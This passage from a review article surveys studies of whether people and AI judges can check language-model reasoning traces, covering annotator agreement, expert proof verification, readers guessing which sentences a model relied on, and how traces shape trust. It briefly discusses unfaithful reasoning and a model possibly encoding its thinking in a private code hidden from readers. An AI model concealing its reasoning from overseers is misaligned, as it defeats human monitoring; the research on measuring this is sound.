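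*SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for questions about where things are in a picture. Six annotators scored 198 items, two per item, on whether the answer was correct, whether the reasoning was faithful (here meaning accurate about the picture, not about what caused the answer) and whether it was complete. Agreement was 0.67 for correctness, 0.44 for faithfulness and 0.42 for completeness, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put all the items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

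These correlations are not comparable with kappa. If one rater always scored 0.2 lower than another, their rank correlation would still be 1, although they never gave the same score. Sousa and colleagues chose many items that an AI judge had scored near the middle for faithfulness, and people are likely to disagree more about borderline items. This choice affects the comparison between the three questions less, because the annotators scored the same items on each question.

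Annotators agreed much more on a narrower question in *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models stop reasoning when told to answer directly. Five annotators read 402 pieces of text that models had produced around their final answers and put each into one of five categories: generic or off-topic, a paraphrase of the question, relevant but without inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. A single deduction, calculation or comparison counted as "explicit reasoning", even if it was wrong.

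On average, the annotators' verdicts on whether a response contained explicit reasoning matched those of the language model GPT-5.5 in 98.8% of 600 responses. Of these, 198 had no text to judge and counted as matches automatically, so each annotator differed from GPT-5.5 on about 7 of the remaining 402 on average. When two annotators give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them differs from GPT-5.5, so pairs of annotators disagreed on at most about 14 of the 402 texts (3.6%) on average. If at least a tenth of the texts received each verdict, alpha was 0.8 or more.

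| Study | What the judges decided | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Whether the text contains any inference | At least 96% | – |
| Uesato and colleagues | Which step has the first major mistake | 92% | 0.915 |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Which answer the trace supports | 80% | 0.70 |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Whether the trace has enough information | 79% | 0.53 |
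| Jacovi and colleagues | Whether a paragraph supports the step | – | 0.49 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Whether the step follows from earlier ones | – | 0.46 |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Whether the trace is coherent | 69.7% | 0.39 |
| Uesato and colleagues | Whether a right-answer trace is free of mistakes | 87% | 0.34 |

The studies used different people and material, so the order of the rows is only suggestive. Agreement tends to be higher when the instructions tell judges what to look for, such as a calculation or the answer that a trace leads to, than when judges have to set their own threshold for labels such as "coherent" or "important".

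Labels also depend on the rule for steps that follow a mistake. Suppose a trace adds 12 and 9 to get 22, then halves 22 to get 11. The halving is valid in itself but starts from a wrong number. Uesato and colleagues would label it incorrect, Lightman and colleagues would stop before reaching it, and REVEAL leaves its correctness undefined. An annotator who forgot the rule could reasonably disagree with one who remembered it. Earlier mistakes contributed to the disagreement on 29% of REVEAL's disputed logical steps.

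A narrower question can also raise agreement by leaving out whether the reasoning is sound. Lei and colleagues' annotators could agree almost perfectly that a text contained a deduction without checking whether it was valid. This design was right for their purpose, but a developer could not use such labels to reward sound reasoning. Asking annotators for the first mistake is a better compromise, because the question is specific and the answer still depends on whether the steps are right.

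### Why harder material went to specialists

Clear instructions do not help a judge who cannot follow the step. By 2025, language models were writing proofs for olympiad problems, where a step may depend on a theorem that most people have never heard of. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by three leading models to 80 recent competition problems. Most of the annotators had advanced graduate education in mathematics, and all of them had the official solutions to refer to.

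Annotators had to mark a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. They also had to check that the solution stated and applied every supporting result correctly. A sentence such as "X follows from Y" received no credit if the solution had not properly justified Y. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

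The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, including a pilot study and three rounds of review. In REVEAL, five annotators labelled each step and took 5 to 10 minutes each, for a total of 25 to 50 minutes. So specialists did not necessarily need more time per step than a panel of non-experts on easier material, although specialists are harder to find and presumably cost more.

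A larger panel of non-experts would be a poor substitute for a competent judge if its members could not follow the proofs. Their errors would probably not be independent, since anyone who can't check a step has to rely on how convincing it sounds. Weaker AI checkers made errors of this kind on the same solutions. Pandit and colleagues report that they marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores for one, Llama 3.3 70B, imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the incorrect ones. Five copies of such a checker would outvote a competent judge on most of the mistakes. People may behave differently, but those who can't follow the proofs also have trouble checking the steps.

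*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of subjects with expert labels. Its five datasets span medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Each contains long solutions that experts either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific errors they found. The researchers found some of the flawed solutions by looking for answers that models got wrong. For others, they asked a model to insert a flaw, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

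Such labels are slow and expensive to produce, and most earlier experiments on helping people supervise AI recorded only whether a judge accepted or rejected an answer. Recchia and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a judge can reject a bad solution for a bad reason. For example, a judge who rejects every flawed six-step solution but picks the step to blame at random will always give the right verdict on those solutions, while finding the real mistake only one time in six. A judge who rejects solutions for the wrong reasons may do well in one experiment and fail when the solutions are written differently.

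To detect this, a researcher needs to know where the real mistake is, and in medicine or advanced mathematics usually only a specialist can find it. Testing whether non-experts can also recognise these mistakes requires both groups to judge the same items.

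## Guessing which reasoning steps a model relied on

To understand how a model reached its answer, readers need to know which sentences in its reasoning it relied on. This is a question of faithfulness, whereas people who label the steps of a reasoning trace judge validity, or whether each step is right. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can identify the sentences a model relied on. Readers did barely better than chance, though problems with the test's answer key may partly explain the result.

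### Causal dependence between sentences

A sentence depends causally on an earlier one, in this test, if deleting the earlier sentence changes the meaning of the later one. To measure this, the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, left the rest of the text in place and had the model write the later sentence again:

s′ₜ = M(q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, sₖ₊₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here q is the problem, M is the model, sₖ is the deleted sentence, sₜ is the target sentence, and s′ₜ is its new version. The researchers set M to pick its most probable next word every time, so that any difference between sₜ and s′ₜ came from the deletion. An AI model then rated how similar the two versions were in meaning, from 1 to 10.

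One of their examples is a problem about running sprints, where the right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Someone following the arithmetic would probably pass over that sentence because it contains no number and no fact about the runner. It could still influence the text that follows, because a model that has just written it is likely to start setting out steps.

### What the readers got right

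The 80 participants, all with university degrees, came from Prolific and earned bonuses for accuracy. Each answered 50 questions about traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school mathematics problems. Each question showed the trace up to a target sentence and offered four earlier sentences, only one of which was crucial. As a hint, it also showed how the target sentence would begin if the crucial sentence were missing.

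On average, participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. The median time per question was 44 seconds, and taking longer did not help.

| Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Science or technical background / other background | 28% / 30% |
| Bachelor's degree / master's degree | 28% / 29% |
| Familiar with reasoning traces / unfamiliar | 29% / 30% |
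| Traces from DeepSeek-R1 / from Qwen3-32B | 37.8% / 20.9% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. People who used AI tools often or expected to do well scored no higher than the rest. The test can't show how people without degrees would do.

Scores varied slightly more than luck would explain. If every reader had a 29% chance of getting each of 50 independent questions right, the standard deviation would be about 6.4 points, but it was 8.6. Some readers may have been a little better than others, but none of the researchers' measurements identified which ones.

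The overall average also obscures a difference between the two models. Random guessing would score about 25%. Readers did clearly better than that on DeepSeek-R1's traces but scored only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which suggests that the wrong options were attractive. The gap may be partly due to which questions the researchers happened to select, since there were only about 25 per model.

### Agreement without accuracy

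On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. That would almost never happen if they were guessing, so they must have shared some idea of what mattered. But the popular choice was right on only 10 of these 25 questions (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. Random answers would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time.

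The most popular choice was also right on 40% of all 50 questions, so it must have been right on 10 of the 25 questions where readers agreed less. That is the same rate as on the questions where they agreed more, so strong agreement was no sign of a correct answer. Voting still improved on the average reader, who was right 29% of the time.

In the ImageNet studies, where the majority vote set the label, a shared mistake of this kind would have gone unnoticed.

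### Problems with the answer key

The answer key depends on a single rerun of the model after each sentence deletion. In a trace about a shop that discounts every second glass, the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" At least half of the readers chose the sentence that works out the discounted price. The correct answer was the trace's first sentence, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model began to state the total instead of checking it.

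No obvious line of reasoning connects "Okay, let's see" to a check more than a dozen sentences later. The model may have been nearly undecided about how to start the target sentence. Suppose it gives "Wait" a 51% probability as the first word and "Therefore" 49%. Because it always picks the more likely word, a deletion that moves two percentage points from "Wait" to "Therefore" changes the whole sentence, and the test counts this as dependence. A deletion that lowers the probability of "Wait" from 95% to 55% has a much larger effect, but the test misses it because the sentence stays the same.

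In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace can't support causal claims, because a model could have continued the same text in many ways. In their main experiments, they regenerated the rest of the trace 100 times for each sentence. They also found that models often restore a deleted idea later, which can hide its importance.

Repetition causes a similar problem in the readers' test. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Readers most often chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep, but the right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." Although the calculation needs both facts, the Charleston sentence was marked wrong because the sentence just before the target repeats the same fact, so deleting the earlier copy removed no information.

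In the similarity ratings, a change of wording or method can also count as a change in the reasoning. In a problem about a dance class, the original target finds 25% of 16 by dividing 16 by 4, while the new version starts to multiply by 0.25, which gives the same quantity. At least half of the readers got this question right, so such cases don't always lower readers' scores.

Even a perfect measurement may show that a sentence the proof needs has little effect on the model's answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong model may reach the right answer from any point in an easy problem, so a logically necessary step can fail to make that answer more likely. They found fewer influential steps in easy collections such as GSM8K, the source of the problems in the readers' test, than in harder competition problems. Using easy problems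 kept the test from depending on readers' mathematical knowledge, but it probably also made the model depend less, and less consistently, on any one sentence.

#### Other ways to measure dependence

A different method might have produced a different answer key. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on 20 traces from harder mathematics problems. One replaced a sentence with others of different meaning and measured how often a later sentence still appeared. The other blocked the model from attending to the sentence and measured how the model's word predictions changed. The two methods' results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

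Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, because the measurements are noisy and only the first method includes indirect effects. But it is low for grading readers, since someone who did well against one method's answer key could do badly against the other's. The study does give some support to the sprint example, because sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt tended to influence the final answer more than sentences that did calculations.

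In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) made tasks in which they could predict exactly how changing a step should change the answer. A model had to follow a chain of made-up facts and write down each intermediate result. When the researchers edited one of these results in the text, Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. When they left the text alone and swapped in the internal activity from a run with a different result, it switched to the predicted answer 76.9% of the time.

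By the stricter internal test, a reader who assumed that every stated step mattered would be right about 75% of the time. For a smaller model on the longest chains, that reader would be right only 30% of the time. Readers' success therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, so the 29% in Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's test is not a general estimate of how well people read traces.

### Which conclusions survive

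The test shows that educated readers, even with a hint, are poor at predicting how a model's next sentence will change when an earlier one is deleted, and that agreement among them does not reliably indicate that they are right. These results hold even if the deletions reveal little about the model's reasoning, because a reader who understood the model well could have predicted its quirks too.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg go further and conclude that models use language in a way that is foreign to people. In a follow-up, *State over Tokens* (2025), they and Shauli Ravfogel compare a model to someone whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The words let the person continue the work, but they may leave out most of the thinking or be in a private code. For example, a program could compute the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 while writing 11,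 11, 12, 15, 24 if it subtracted 10 from each number before using it.

A model could work like this, but the readers' scores are not good evidence that these models did. Near-ties and repeated facts would produce low scores even for a model that used every word in its ordinary sense.

The scores also don't show that readers can't check the reasoning. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people from university classes about short traces by GPT-5. In plain step-by-step traces, participants located a planted error 95.5% of the time, apparently in 21 of 22 trials. Yet they agreed poorly on which step led most directly to the answer (Krippendorff's alpha 0.30) and hardly at all on which step gave important support (0.07). Lim and colleagues reported agreement rather than accuracy on these questions because they considered the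 correct dependencies too hard to define.

### Experts and AI judges

No one appears to have published results from specialists or AI judges on the same 50 questions. The closest evidence comes from other traces and suggests that expertise mainly improves agreement.

For *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), four of the researchers marked how the steps of 31 traces connect, for example when one step is inferred from another or checks it. Working independently in pairs, they agreed closely on these links (alpha of 0.92). But the links did not match the causal dependencies that the team measured inside models. Although the annotators were only trying to describe the text, the mismatch means that a reader could understand a trace's structure almost perfectly and still not know which steps influenced which.

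Two experts in language-model reasoning judged faithfulness directly for *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They read more than 1,000 traces and looked for signs such as skipped steps or reasons invented to fit an answer. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across subjects, but only after they had discussed disputed cases and discarded those they couldn't settle. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that no one can observe the model's true reasoning to check the labels.

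The researchers then compared automatic methods with the experts' verdicts, using the F1 score, which rewards finding unfaithful traces without raising false alarms. On logic problems from four models, a test that removed steps scored 28 to 45 out of 100, compared with 25 to 37 for random guessing. An AI judge that read the whole trace scored 55 to 78. The AI judge may be better at detecting unfaithfulness, or it may be picking up on the same suspicious wording as the experts. The scores can't distinguish these explanations without a separate check on the experts' verdicts.

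Du and colleagues tested AI judges against measurements of the model's behaviour. They resampled the rest of a trace 50 times from each step, and defined a step's influence as

A = P(same final answer, with the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

The researchers counted a step as consequential if they were confident that it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one trace, two similar sentences suggested there might be an error, but one changed nothing and the other raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

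Noise in the measurements limits how well any judge can do, and the best judge without special training fell far below that limit. The researchers then trained models on measured values from other traces. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked as most influential, 55–60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, which is close to the limit. In traces with right answers, only 8–16% were consequential, where the limit was 72%.

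Influential steps may be easier to identify when the answer is wrong, partly because the model often settles on a wrong answer only when it states it, which gives a judge an obvious step to pick. When the answer was right, even training on measured examples left most influential steps unidentified, so clearer instructions or more careful reading would probably not be enough for a person to find them.

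## Deciding whether an answer is right from its reasoning trace

Most people who read a reasoning trace want to know whether the answer is right and don't need to know which sentences influenced the model. A trace could help them even if it is a poor record of how the model worked, as long as traces that lead to wrong answers look different from those that lead to right ones.

### Exam problems that most readers could not solve

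Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates on Prolific and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem without it. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, and four of the eight answers each person saw were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, on top of a $3 fee.

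The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 25. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of that trace by another model, similar to what commercial chatbots display
- a one-sided explanation, in which the model DeepSeek-V3 argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong

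In the table below, recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and false trust is the share that were wrong, so these two add up to 100%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Precision | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
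| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 59.1% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. For traces, the table does not support this. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but they accepted wrong answers at the same rate. (Another table in the paper has slightly different figures, which imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 55%. That is still far less than the rise for right answers, from 61% to 76%.)

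All four kinds of explanation reduced false trust below the level for answers shown without one, so the paper is also wrong to describe two-sided explanations as the only kind that did.

The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is a simple measure of how well people told them apart. It was 6 percentage points when people saw only the answer, 15 with summaries, 16 with one-sided explanations, and 21 with either traces or two-sided explanations. By this measure, traces were as informative as two-sided explanations, but people who read traces accepted both right and wrong answers more often.

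Whether that willingness is a problem depends on how often the model is right. If 90% of its answers were right and people's acceptance rates stayed the same, readers of traces would judge 72% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for readers of two-sided explanations. Someone who accepted every answer without reading the explanation would be right 90% of the time but would never catch a mistake. Two-sided explanations make more sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

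All these comparisons are uncertain because each group made only about 200 judgments, half of them about wrong answers. Even if every judgment were independent, the effect of traces on the acceptance of wrong answers could be anywhere from a 14-point drop to a 14-point rise. The rise in the acceptance of right answers could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The true margins of error are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone.

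Palod and colleagues used two-sided explanations as the baseline in all their significance tests, so they never tested traces against bare answers. They report that people judged answers significantly more accurately with two-sided explanations than with bare answers. But in their simpler comparison, the gain was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so there may have been no gain. The significant result comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. Such a model would usually give a wider interval than the simple comparison, so its narrower interval is odd.

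#### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew it also gave their own answer. The next table shows accuracy at each level of familiarity, with false trust in brackets.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
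|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who said they knew the answer did best when they saw only the model's answer or a short summary. They could compare the model's answer with their own, and a long trace or a list of possible objections may have made them doubt a sound judgment. People who were unsure did best with two-sided explanations. People who could not solve the problem had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust when they saw traces, although Palod and colleagues favour two-sided explanations for them too. Each figure covers only part of a group's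 judgments, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

The last column is the most relevant to non-experts. Its best result, 58.9%, is only about nine points better than a coin toss.

#### What readers found helpful

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces. V3 wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, using only the question and R1's answer, so they contained no information about how R1 had reached that answer. As with highlights, a high rating was not evidence that an explanation was faithful.

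Participants accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they rated helpful, but only 36% of those whose traces they rated unhelpful. The published percentages imply that 45% of the answers in the first group and 56% in the second were wrong. An unhelpful rating was therefore a warning sign, but a much weaker one than participants' verdicts would suggest. Participants may have based their verdicts on how helpful the traces seemed. However, they gave the verdict before the rating, and someone who has just rejected an answer may be reluctant to call its reasoning helpful.

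Two-sided explanations can have a different weakness, because V3 had to argue against every answer, including the right ones. For an integral that R1 had evaluated correctly, V3 listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not identify any in the answer itself. Readers who noticed this could have taken it as a sign that the answer was right, but others might have rejected the answer because of a hypothetical objection.

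### Planted errors and preferred formats

In the exam study, a wrong answer could result from a mistake anywhere in a long trace. Lim and colleagues instead planted single errors in traces that averaged about four steps, so they knew what their 50 university students should find. They started with 27 problems, split equally among school arithmetic, questions that combine several facts, and puzzles in logic or symbols. GPT-5 had solved all of them correctly in six formats. The researchers then planted a miscalculation or a false premise in 42 traces, covering nine of the problems.

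The table shows how students did with each format. A trace counts as flagged if the student chose a step as the likely error or answered "I cannot determine". The last column shows how many students later chose each format as the most helpful overall; five saw no difference.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Planted error located | Correct traces flagged | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 26 (58%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
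| Plain step-by-step trace | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 46 (65%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan followed by solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 13 |
| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
| Template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |

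The table counts all flawed traces, but the location rates Lim and colleagues report (95.5% for plain traces) exclude traces where the student chose no step.

Students flagged more than 90% of the flawed traces in every format, while people who read traces in the exam study rejected only 46% of wrong answers. The students had easier problems and shorter traces, and being asked which step contained an error directed their attention to the steps. They also saw the same problem in all six formats, with errors in some versions and not in others. A student who noticed different numbers in two versions would know that at least one was wrong without checking the arithmetic. Someone reading a single trace can't make that comparison, so these rates probably overstate how often people would catch errors in ordinary use.

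The formats differed much more in how well students located the error. Students flagged nearly every flawed plan-and-solution trace but found the planted error in only half of them. This may be because the plan and the solution cover the same material, so a reader can notice the problem in the wrong place. However, each format's result depends on just six planted errors (nine for the last two formats in the table), so one awkwardly placed error could account for much of the difference.

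The difference in false alarms is even weaker evidence. Lim and colleagues emphasise that students wrongly flagged 20.8% of correct traces written as smaller questions (five false alarms), compared with 7.7% of plain ones (two). If those seven false alarms were spread at random across the traces in both formats, there would be about an 18% chance of at least five being on the smaller questions.

The researchers conclude that students preferred formats that were worse for checking. Their best example, the plan-and-solution format, got the most votes for overall helpfulness although students located only half of its errors. But it beat the plain trace by only two votes. Students also had a reasonable idea of what helped with particular tasks. The plain trace got the most votes for making errors easy to detect, and the series of smaller questions got the most for making them easy to locate,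 with the plain trace second. Students located the most errors in these two formats. Asking about a specific task seems to have been more informative than asking about overall helpfulness.

#### A structured format with real mistakes

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap between opinion and performance using a model's own mistakes. Eighty Prolific participants each checked four answers by Llama 3.3 70B to school word problems, two right and two wrong. One group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other saw a structured version that divided the solution into self-contained steps, gave each step's goal, premises and result, and let readers click to see which earlier steps each one depended on.

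Participants rated the structured version easier to use than the ordinary one (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged only 62% of its answers correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary version. This difference is not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the structure made people less accurate, only that they can prefer a format without checking answers any better. Schröppel suggests that the length of the structured answers, which were about three times as long, may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure.

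The problems needed only school arithmetic, but many participants accepted both of the wrong answers they saw. Only 13 of the 37 people in the structured group and 24 of the 43 in the ordinary group recognised at least one. People therefore accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers in the structured format and at least 44% in the ordinary one.

This is very different from the detection rates for planted errors, even though some of Lim and colleagues' problems came from the same collection. Llama 3.3 70B answers about 95% of that collection correctly, so the wrong answers come from the few problems that are hard for it, and those may also be hard for people. An error that a researcher plants in an otherwise sound solution is likely to be easier to find.

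Of the 122 people Schröppel recruited, 36 copied text from the problems or answers at least twice, despite a warning after the first time. Schröppel excluded them to prevent the use of outside tools. Anyone who pays people to check reasoning online without monitoring copying may get another AI model's judgment instead of a person's.

### Missing steps and confident wording

A missing step may be harder to notice than an arithmetic error, which leaves a wrong number on the page. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether people notice that a necessary step is missing. Each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers read one everyday scenario with an image, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

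The researchers began with reasoning that two annotators had checked for errors. They left some of it intact and edited the rest to remove a needed step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. Annotators confirmed that 95.8% of the edited versions contained the intended error.

| Type of reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Average trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
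| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking the image or scenario. But to notice a missing step, the reader must work out what the argument needs. Some workers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, and in those cases their answer was arguably reasonable. Omissions matter because they were also the most common fault in unedited reasoning from six models. They appeared in roughly 56–68% of the samples, according to an AI judge whose verdicts usually matched those of two human annotators.

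Workers who missed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without a planted error. Those who noticed one gave it 1.99. Workers who agreed more with the verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29), but the experiment can't show whether agreeing made them read less critically or finding nothing wrong led them to agree.

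The researchers also varied the wording. Workers reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the text contained words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% when the wording was neutral, and 40.5% when it contained words such as "definitely" and "clear". These rates average about 46%, compared with 58% for the three flawed types, so they seem to include the reasoning without planted errors. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But confident wording had the largest effect on missing steps, so it probably also led workers to miss some real errors.

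More specific instructions might help. An AI judge given the same material found 31% of the missing steps when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of error types to look for. Its false positive rate was 20% both times. The human workers got only the general question, so the study does not show whether a list would have helped them as much. With an instruction aimed only at missing steps, the AI judge found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

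### When the reader knows something the model does not

A reader who cannot check a model's reasoning may still have good reason to doubt its conclusion, such as knowing a relevant fact that the model was never given. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people use such knowledge when they can see the model's reasoning. They asked 752 Prolific participants to act as hiring managers and predict whether invented job candidates had been hired.

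Each candidate had a score from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers generated the outcomes with a logistic model, in which the chance of being hired rises with

1.0 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

An extra point for personality fit multiplied the odds of being hired by about 4.5 (e^1.5), compared with 2.7 for education and 3.3 for experience, so fit was the most useful of the three scores.

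Participants learned from ten past decisions and then judged 20 candidates by education and experience alone. For the next 20, they also saw a personality fit score. The AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this score, and the researchers told participants so. For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the model's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw brief or longer reasoning.

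| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, without personality fit | Agreement with the AI, with personality fit | Gain in accuracy from personality fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Longer | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the extra score and became much more accurate. But people who saw reasoning still followed the AI more often than people who saw none, even though they knew the AI lacked the most useful information. Their accuracy also improved by two or three points less. Both differences are statistically significant, although the accuracy difference for the brief reasoning only just passes the usual threshold (p = 0.042). The length of the reasoning made little difference to how often people agreed with the AI.

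The smaller gains probably overstate the harm. When participants had no information beyond what the AI had, seeing its reasoning led them to follow its recommendations more often and made them slightly more accurate, which left less room for improvement. The four-point rise in agreement once they knew the personality scores is more direct evidence that reasoning made people give their own knowledge less weight, though some of the extra agreement will have been with correct recommendations.

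Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning before showing it to participants, because the original was too long to read. For the longer version, they told the model to give three alternative reasons that supported the final decision. For the brief version, they told it to give a single line of reasoning and a clear decision, and to avoid phrases such as "difficult to decide". The rewriting would have removed many of the doubts and contrary considerations that might have made a reader think again.

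Participants therefore read something closer to the one-sided explanations in the exam study than to a full trace. The experiment did not test whether an unedited trace, with its false starts and revisions, would have had the same effect. But commercial chatbots tend to show users condensed reasoning, so the edited text may be closer to what most people see.

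## Arguments written to support right and wrong answers

A model's explanation normally supports the answer the model chose, so a reader may find it convincing because the answer is right or only because the explanation is well written. Researchers can separate these two causes by having people or models argue for both right and wrong answers, then testing whether readers can tell which answers are right.

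### Reasons for and against common-sense answers

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions that need no special knowledge, half about social situations and half about everyday facts. The researchers kept the correct option and one random wrong option for each question. For each option, GPT-4o wrote a short argument that it was plausible and another that it was not. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for the correct answer, "bedroom", was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs.

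Workers on Prolific rated how plausible each option was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows their average ratings and, in brackets, the change from ratings made without any argument. The first row is calculated from the published changes.

| Argument shown | Social, correct option | Social, wrong option | Everyday, correct option | Everyday, wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
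| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the option | 3.84 (−0.26) | 2.81 (+0.47) | 3.91 (−0.44) | 2.86 (+0.45) |
| Against the option | 2.72 (−1.39) | 1.85 (−0.49) | 3.28 (−1.08) | 1.96 (−0.45) |
| Both | 3.36 (−0.75) | 2.39 (+0.05) | 3.70 (−0.65) | 2.24 (−0.17) |

Supporting arguments made wrong options seem more plausible but correct ones less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers infer that it is no more than plausible.

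Every kind of argument brought the ratings of correct and wrong options closer together. On social questions, the gap shrank from 1.77 points to 1.03 with supporting arguments and to 0.97 with arguments both for and against. One-sided arguments could reverse the order, as correct social options with an argument against them averaged 2.72, slightly below the 2.81 for wrong options with an argument in their favour.

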